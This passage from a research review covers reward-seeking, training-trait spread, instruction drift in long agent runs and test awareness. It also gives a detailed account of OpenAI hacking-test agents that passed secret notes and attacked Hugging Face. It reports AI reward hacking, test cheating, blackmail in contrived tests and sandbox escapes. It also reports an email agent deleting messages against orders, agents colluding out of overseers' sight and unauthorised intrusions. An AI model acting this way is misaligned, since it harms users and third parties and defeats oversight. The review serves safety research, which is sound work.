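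Traits can pass between models through training examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained to imitate examples written by another model, the teacher. The trained model sometimes got confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing certain prompts from the training data did not eliminate either trait, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. They don't yet know which features of the examples carried the traits, so developers cannot count on filtering out the bad examples.

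### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that could rig the tests but writes an honest program because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. This model is seeking reward without hacking it, and it behaves well only as long as it expects cheating to be caught. A model can also hack without seeking reward, for example if it has learned to skip a difficult test out of habit, without any reasoning about graders.

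A habit of this kind is useful in one environment, while working out what the grader wants may help in all of them. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that models reinforcement learning mathematically, explores what follows from this difference. On each attempt, the model in the post either reasons about what will score well or relies on a "local skill" suited to that environment. If a share *p* of attempts are reward-seeking, with an average score of *s*, and the others have an average score of *l*, then the expected score is

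*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *l*.

Training increases *p* when *s* is greater than *l*, and the post calls the difference the skill gap. Each approach improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Reward-seeking starts out rare, so the local skill gets nearly all the practice and begins to close the gap. With only one environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts ahead and the local skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to overtake the local skill.

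Adding environments favours reasoning about graders over local skills. Suppose that such reasoning carries over completely between environments, while local skills don't carry over at all. Twenty environments then all raise the same *p*, but the model has to learn a separate local skill for each.

A simplified example shows how abrupt the change can be. Every environment is identical, and the skill gap starts at 0.4 and shrinks by about a tenth per round of training, so it adds up to 4 over the whole run. If training follows the slope of the expected score, each environment raises the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*). The rate includes the factor *p* because training can't reinforce an approach that the model never tries.

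While *p* is small, this rule reduces 1/*p* by about 4 for each environment. If *p* starts at 1%, then 1/*p* starts at 100, and ten environments bring it down to about 60, so reward-seeking still occurs in less than 2% of attempts. After about 25 environments, the reductions add up to 100 and reward-seeking becomes the dominant behaviour. The table gives the results of the full rule.

| Environments | Final share of reward-seeking, starting from 1% | Final share, starting from 0.1% |
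|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 89% | 0.1% |
| 300 | over 99% | over 99% |

The tipping point is at about 27 environments in the middle column and about 250 in the last. A strategy that starts out ten times rarer therefore needs roughly ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern, with an almost straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. In its simulations of environments that differ from one another, more variety still favoured reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills did.

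The post acknowledges that it simplifies by treating every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, adding up the carry-over between environments linearly, and assuming that practising a local skill never helps the reward-seeking approach. It suggests measuring the skill gap and the carry-over in small language models next, because a full commercial training run is too complicated a setting for checking each assumption.

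A commenter raised the more basic objection that a strategy can be useful in many environments without being reward-seeking. Arithmetic is one example. Another is working out what the user wants and doing it carefully, which is as general a strategy as working out what the grader rewards. If the model includes this third strategy, varied training would favour both general strategies over the local skills, and which one won would depend on how often the grader's scores differ from what the user wants. Where the scoring is accurate, both earn the same reward and training favours neither. Each loophole in the scoring gives reward-seeking an advantage. The argument from variety is therefore strongest for a developer who adds environments faster than anyone can check their scoring.

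In the worked example, more environments also meant more training, so the example can't show that variety matters by itself. A fairer test would compare training runs that use the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, could help researchers interpret the results. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups, so it has more empirical support than the toy model.

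### Measuring reward-seeking in a real training run

A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what people want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed to match.

They did this by training two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The second copy's documents had the preferences swapped. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy writes in the style that its documents say the grader prefers, both are following the grader rather than the users. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example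 to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. Its preferences between the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) changed much less, so it had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

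Another test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
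| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the copy that learned to expect a reward for honesty. That copy kept its promise 91% of the time, but its honesty depended on a belief about scoring that the other set of documents could reverse. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

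The clearest evidence of spread comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their work. Højmark and colleagues measured how closely the models' coding style followed the grader's supposed preferences. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 to 15. Choosing between two ways of writing a list is unrelated to editing test files, so the increases suggest that the models had learned something about pleasing graders as well as that particular trick, though the effect was much stronger in gpt-oss-120b.

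The o3 result rests on one training run, and mostly on short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain on some sets of tasks, including the more realistic programming exercises. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that it did not absorb the invented documents. Olmo 3 may also have had too little reinforcement learning, or too few loopholes, for the tendency to develop. Either way, this kind of training does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

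### Good conduct can spread too

If a single feature can spread bad behaviour across many tasks, a single feature should also be able to spread good behaviour. In 2026 Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios, and the models improved on a broad set of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. GPT-OSS-20B improved in subject areas it had not been trained on, did better on separate alignment tests, and became harder to push into a harmful role. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

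The order of training may also matter. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines how a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affect the outcome. It describes a rich-get-richer effect, which also appears in the worked example above, where a strategy that starts at 1% takes over with 30 environments but one that starts at 0.1% barely changes. Developers could benefit from the same effect by making careful, honest work the model's usual approach before reinforcement learning begins, as long as the scoring does not punish honesty.

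These results weaken the claim that breadth makes misalignment more likely. A general model gives a fault more places to appear, but it also lets developers improve conduct in areas they never trained on, which they can't do with separate narrow programs. However, a reward-seeking model may score well on tests of good conduct because it recognises them as tests. If scores rise after training on good traits, the model could have better values or a better idea of what graders are looking for.

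### One shared trait or many separate faults?

A model that cheats on programming tests, flatters its users and exaggerates its progress might have one underlying tendency or three unrelated habits. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that training on a changing mixture of objectives can produce either. The model may settle on one general strategy, learn separate strategies for environments it can tell apart, or keep switching between strategies as the objectives change. The outcome depends on how easily it can tell the environments apart and how much pressure it is under to reuse the same internal mechanisms.

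Changing one part of a model's training and checking for effects on other tasks gives better evidence of spread than finding several kinds of misbehaviour in the same model. Even if their rates rise together during training, the model may just be getting more capable, and so better at each kind separately.

One such experiment would close the loophole in the programming tests, retrain the model on those tests alone, and then measure flattery and exaggeration. If both decline along with the cheating, the three faults probably share a cause, but if only the cheating declines, they are probably separate. However, a reward-seeking model might learn only that somebody now checks its programs. The follow-up tests would therefore need to include tasks where the model has no reason to expect a check, or use invented documents to change what it expects.

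Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing it during training changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This shows that the representation affects what the model does. To show that it underlies a shared trait, researchers would have to find that suppressing it reduces several unrelated kinds of misbehaviour without harming the model's ordinary skills.

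The evidence so far points to a shared tendency in some models. It is strong in Hacker-Opus and in the version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat, weak in Kimi K2.5, and absent from the test of Olmo 3. If the faults are separate, developers have to find and repair each one, and a model with a thousand uses may need a thousand sets of tests. One repair could fix all the faults if they share a cause, but a single loophole in training could also bring them all back.

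## Do agents depart from instructions more often when they work alone for longer?

An agent that works through a whole inbox may have thousands of opportunities to depart from its instructions, compared with one for an agent that files a single email. The longer run is therefore more likely to contain a departure, even if the agent's behaviour at each step never changes. Experiments are needed to find out whether that behaviour also gets worse as the run goes on.

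### The arithmetic of many steps

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of departing from its instructions at each step, its chance of departing at least once in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 steps and 63% for 1,000. This assumes that the steps are independent, the rate stays constant and nothing corrects a departure.

Self-correction lowers the risk. If the agent notices and undoes nine in ten of its departures before they have any effect, the rate of uncorrected departures is 0.01% per step. An early mistake can raise the risk, because an agent that misreads its brief may base every later decision on the misreading. The last column of the table shows the case where this makes a departure five times as likely at each step.

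| Steps | No correction | Agent undoes nine in ten departures | Early mistake raises the rate fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 99% |

The middle column applies only to actions that the agent can reverse. For example, the agent can move an archived email back to the inbox, but it can't take back an email it has sent.

The risk can build up even if the steps aren't independent. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if the chance of a violation at each opportunity is at least ε, whatever has happened so far, then the chance of at least one violation over n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Only occasions when the agent could break the rule count towards n, so an agent that reads 900 files and deletes two has had few opportunities to break a rule about deletion. The total risk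 need not approach certainty if the chance at each opportunity falls fast enough. For example, if that chance starts at 0.1% and halves each time, the total never exceeds 0.2%.

Average rates can also mislead because they don't show how departures are spread across runs. A rate of 0.1% per step could mean that every run carries a small risk at each step, or that one run in 1,000 departs from instructions at every step and the rest never do. In the second case, longer runs produce more departures, but the share of runs with a departure stays at 0.1%.

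### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named a word each turn and asked for a running total. The models had all the knowledge they needed and no planning to do. Most almost always got the first step right, but even the best Qwen or Gemma model tested made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

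To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the earlier answers in the models' histories. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Using a larger model did not remove this effect, but letting the model reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

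Adding numbers wrongly is a lack of skill, so those results may not carry over to misalignment. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) addresses the question more directly. It reports that most of its models did extremely well on single-turn tests, but many drifted from their goals under pressure from earlier material in their context (the text a model processes to produce its next output).

### When the rule drops out

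In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing without her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent started deleting messages. It continued after she told it to stop, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

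The probable cause is compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when an agent's history gets too long, the software around the model replaces the older part with a summary. The summary appears to have omitted Yue's instruction to wait. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. That reply is weak evidence that the instruction was still in the agent's context when the deletions began, because her question had just restated it.

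In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this mechanism on seven models. Each run began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule when the full history was in view. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. Across compacted runs, including some where an attacker tried to push the rule out, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not.

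Chen also gave one model's summaries to another. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, so its good record came mostly from how it summarised. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often follow these norms without any instruction. Yue's request to wait was closer to a company-specific rule.

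Leaving out a rule does no harm if the agent has no way to break it. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) ran 1,800 simulated tasks, separately varying the urgency of the work, whether a summary left out the rule forbidding an action, and whether that action was available. When the rule was missing and the action was available, agents took an unauthorised action in 55% of runs. In ten further kinds of work the rate was 62%, and it fell to 0% when the researchers restored the rule, even though the action was still available.

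An agent that no longer has a rule in its context isn't defying it, so these failures are weak evidence about the model's aims. They are still departures from what the user wanted. The longer an agent works, the more often its software has to summarise the context, and each summary can drop a rule.

Agents can also stop following a rule that is still in their context. Shen and colleagues built 103 scenarios in which a user sets a task with a safety rule, moves on to other things and later asks the agent to resume. They varied the length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule when asking the agent to resume. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

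| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

This is the clearest controlled evidence that length matters. Violations became much more common when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule, but either condition alone had little effect. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens (word fragments), which is short for an agent that works all day.

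In long sessions, agents may be more likely to break prohibitions than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a list of formatting rules during a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have missed the broken ban. The amount of text in the context predicted failures, while the number of turns made almost no difference. One model, Gemma 4 31B, kept nearly all the rules throughout. Nobody has shown that agents stop obeying bans with real consequences at the same rate.

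### How often do agents exceed their authority?

Agents also overstep when their instructions are recent and clear. Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina collected 44 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions and developed them into 286 simulated tasks (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but the agent posts the user's sensitive code there from the user's account.

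Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and combinations that finished more tasks did not overstep less often. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

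Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from situations where agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work. Each run also had a five-minute deadline, so the result can't be used to judge whether agents depart from instructions more often when they work for longer. The researchers leave longer tasks to future research.

In their tests, agents that finished without consulting the user overstepped in 21.6% of runs, compared with 14.0% for agents that consulted the user first. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of work. But the agents chose when to ask, so the caution that led an agent to ask may also have kept it from overstepping. The simulated user was also always available and refused any proposal that went too far, which a busy person might not do.

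*DelegationBench* (2026), a later test of when agents should ask permission, points out that Zhang and colleagues measure only overreach. An agent that asked permission to open every file could therefore get a perfect score and be useless. A more direct test of whether working alone for longer matters would give agents the same long task and randomly assign them to check in with a person every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps.

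### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Some researchers have tested the same model in chat and with tools, so that differences between models can't explain the results. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that models often refused an unsafe request in chat but carried it out when they had tools. In some cases, a model with tools carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a smaller effect for harmful requests that involve images. With tools, models failed to refuse 5.7 percentage points more often on average, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

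Part of the explanation may be that a model's internal signals for harm and refusal are weaker when it works as an agent. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) measured how well a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.927 for requests in chat format and 0.834 for requests in agent format. *Behavior Beyond Text* found a weaker refusal signal in four of five models when they were choosing actions, but strengthening the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the five.

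The software around a model can make it more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models alone and inside scientific agents, using an automated attack called PAIR that keeps rewording a harmful request. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 2% of the time when the model ran alone and 60% of the time when it ran inside either of two chemistry agents. For GPT-5.2, one of those agents reduced the success rate from 56% to 36%.

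These experiments mostly involve misuse, where a person makes a harmful request, so they are only indirect evidence about misalignment. They do show that giving a model tools can change its behaviour before a long run begins.

### Systematic or incoherent?

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), the best-known early test of misaligned agents, put models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies, where the models learned that somebody planned to replace them. Some resorted to blackmail, in scenarios that deliberately left them few other options. In later monitoring of real use, reported with Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic found oversteps in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs), and these served the user's task rather than any independent goal. A long run contains many completions, so the rate per run could be much higher.

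An agent with a stable wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a muddled one should fail differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, separate the two by running the same task many times. Suppose an agent repeatedly gets the job of removing duplicate files. If it deletes the tax folder every time, the error is bias, but if it deletes a different folder each time, the error is variance. They write

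error = bias² + variance,

and define incoherence as variance divided by error.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This could be simply because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

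Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour improves. If bias falls from 10 to 2 and variance falls from 10 to 8, total error halves but incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. The result is therefore about the kind of failure to expect in a long run, not the number of failures.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues doubt that training had rewarded the models for the wrong thing on them. When training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable. Hacker-Opus, the model that Anthropic trained in environments full of loopholes, fits that prediction because it consistently pursued high scores across many tasks.

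The remedy depends on whether the errors come from variance or bias. Averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but doesn't reduce bias. Averaging works for exam answers, but not for actions an agent can't undo and repeat, such as deleting an inbox.

### Newer models and awareness of being tested

More autonomy does not have to lead to more overstepping. In one of Anthropic's tests, models work in a deliberately weakened sandbox that they could escape. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The figure was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, Help Net Security reported in November 2026 in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. All three models could have overstepped, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

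The high figure for Mythos 5 is consistent with its behaviour elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking skills with internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The low figure for Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it did better on a set of tests somebody built. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. On LessWrong, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's audits. Internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts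 for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse.

A small experiment with Fable 5.2, a companion model to Mythos 5.2, suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut that to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

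If suspicion reduced oversteps in the sandbox test by the same factor of about five, Mythos 5.2 would overstep in roughly 15% of scenarios when it suspected nothing. That is still well below 39%, so the improvement is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. This estimate is rough because the two tests measure different behaviour.

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured had large effects in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey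 in real work.

An AI agent that wrongly believes it is in a test can cause real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models were told during an evaluation that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

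This problem may be worst in long tests. A ten-minute task set in an invented company needs only a few convincing emails, but over a week of simulated work an agent has many more chances to notice signs that the company isn't real, such as customers who never call back. Records of real use avoid this problem, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between its safety tests and production directly.

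## What happens when many copies of a system act together?

Most of the tests described so far involved one agent doing one task, but a developer can start thousands of copies of the same model at once and give each a different task. The copies have the same weights, so they have the same faults. They can also influence one another by leaving messages or files where other copies will find them.

### Shared faults

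Suppose a firm uses 1,000 programs from 1,000 unrelated suppliers, and each has a 1% chance of having a flaw that makes it mishandle foreign invoices. About ten of the programs will have the flaw. If the firm instead runs 1,000 copies of one model, and that model has a 1% chance of having the flaw, there is a 99% chance that no copies are faulty and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The average number of faulty programs is ten in both cases. Real copies behave less uniformly, because each works with different material and language models choose their words partly at random.

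Shared faults also make copies less useful as checks on one another. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, all three will overlook the same error only 0.1% of the time. But if half of those misses come from a blind spot that every copy has, three copies would all overlook about 5% of errors, and adding more copies would not bring that below 5%.

Copies can also fail because they all make the same choice. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. This took at least six requests to option A and at least two to option B, so a group whose members all chose A could not succeed. In some groups every agent saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different random number. One model chose A about as often with different numbers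 (158 of 216 requests) as with a shared number (160), but the choices within each group were more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups with different numbers completed every job.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a known flaw in a piece of software, and the agent must write an attack that uses it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

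These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

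According to OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from controlling a single worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

### How the behaviour developed in training

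The behaviour began with broken tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It spent a long time looking for a workaround. Four days later another agent needed a protein database it could not reach. It guessed that agents elsewhere might have the file, and left a note asking them to upload it. The next day other agents found notes like this and began adding their own.

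Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that researchers had given the agents tasks that should have been impossible. OpenAI said that nobody meant the tasks to be impossible and that such faults are hard to eliminate from large-scale training.

Training then rewarded some of the workarounds. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its interface had no way to set the time. It gained powers over the computer that nobody had given it, changed the time and received a good score. OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that both cheating and this kind of probing had become more common over training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

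OpenAI believes the messages began because agents were trained to communicate through an official tool on joint projects, and this skill carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI's own review after the event. OpenAI could test it by training a similar model without the official tool and checking whether the messages still appear.

### Warnings and recognition

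OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The table gives the main events of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access; around this time an internal OpenAI team notices activity on the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the message board, but on-call staff decide not to stop the run |
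| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents brings down the internal service that hosts the board, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affects its own data |
| 19 July | Another alarm reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
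| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and recognises the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

OpenAI recognised its agents' involvement nine days after the first intrusion and a week after the last. The alarm of 27 June had come two weeks before the attack, so the delay had little to do with missing alarms. People at OpenAI had seen the board, but the company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the board's significance in early July.

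OpenAI did not end the attack either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### Why the agents joined

Most of the agents on the board had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. If so, some of the "correct" answers must have come from unintended methods, since only 22% of the tasks are unsolved.

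Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer, and some had far larger allowances than its products offer. This doesn't show that agents became more willing to misbehave as a run went on, because an agent that works for longer has more chances to come across the board. Agents with solvable tasks could also finish and leave, so those still working late in a run disproportionately had impossible tasks.

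The two investigations differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly looking for information about the scorer, the program that would grade them. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer in their reasoning and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main target for about 60 and solutions for about 30. Both aims are reward hacking, and neither is an attempt to do damage. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

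The attack also rested on a mistaken belief about the scoring. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out the answers they needed to submit. But they inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. One agent reported the false belief to its successor as an established fact, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist.

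Shared faults explain part of this. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. They also understood one another's very terse notes, and METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models. Two agents seem to have independently invented the same system of personal mailboxes, about five hours apart.

The attack grew so large because the agents influenced one another. About 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face when one of them found a way in and others learned of it. Within hours, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active were working on it. One long-running agent acted as an organiser and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents accepted experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help others.

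Sharing discoveries can greatly increase the number of agents that get in, even if the agents are no more skilled or willing to cheat. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way in by itself. If they work alone, an average of 0.7 agents get in. If they post every discovery on a common board, there is about a 50% chance that all 700 get in, for an average of about 350.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part. Another asked the board whether it should email a real researcher for access to data, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task,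 or that they had no way to do it.

### Limits of the outside investigation

METR provides the most detailed public account of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI set limits on the work. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The company chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. The training history and most of the timeline above therefore rest on OpenAI's account.

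OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says that any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It acknowledges that, while editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings.

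Because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. Nobody closely checked some of the results, including the counts of motives. Agents had also altered small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts.

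OpenAI had shut down the research model by then, so the investigators couldn't rerun the test without a message board. Rerunning it would have separated the two effects by showing how many copies would have attacked another company without any encouragement.

### Teams with a common goal

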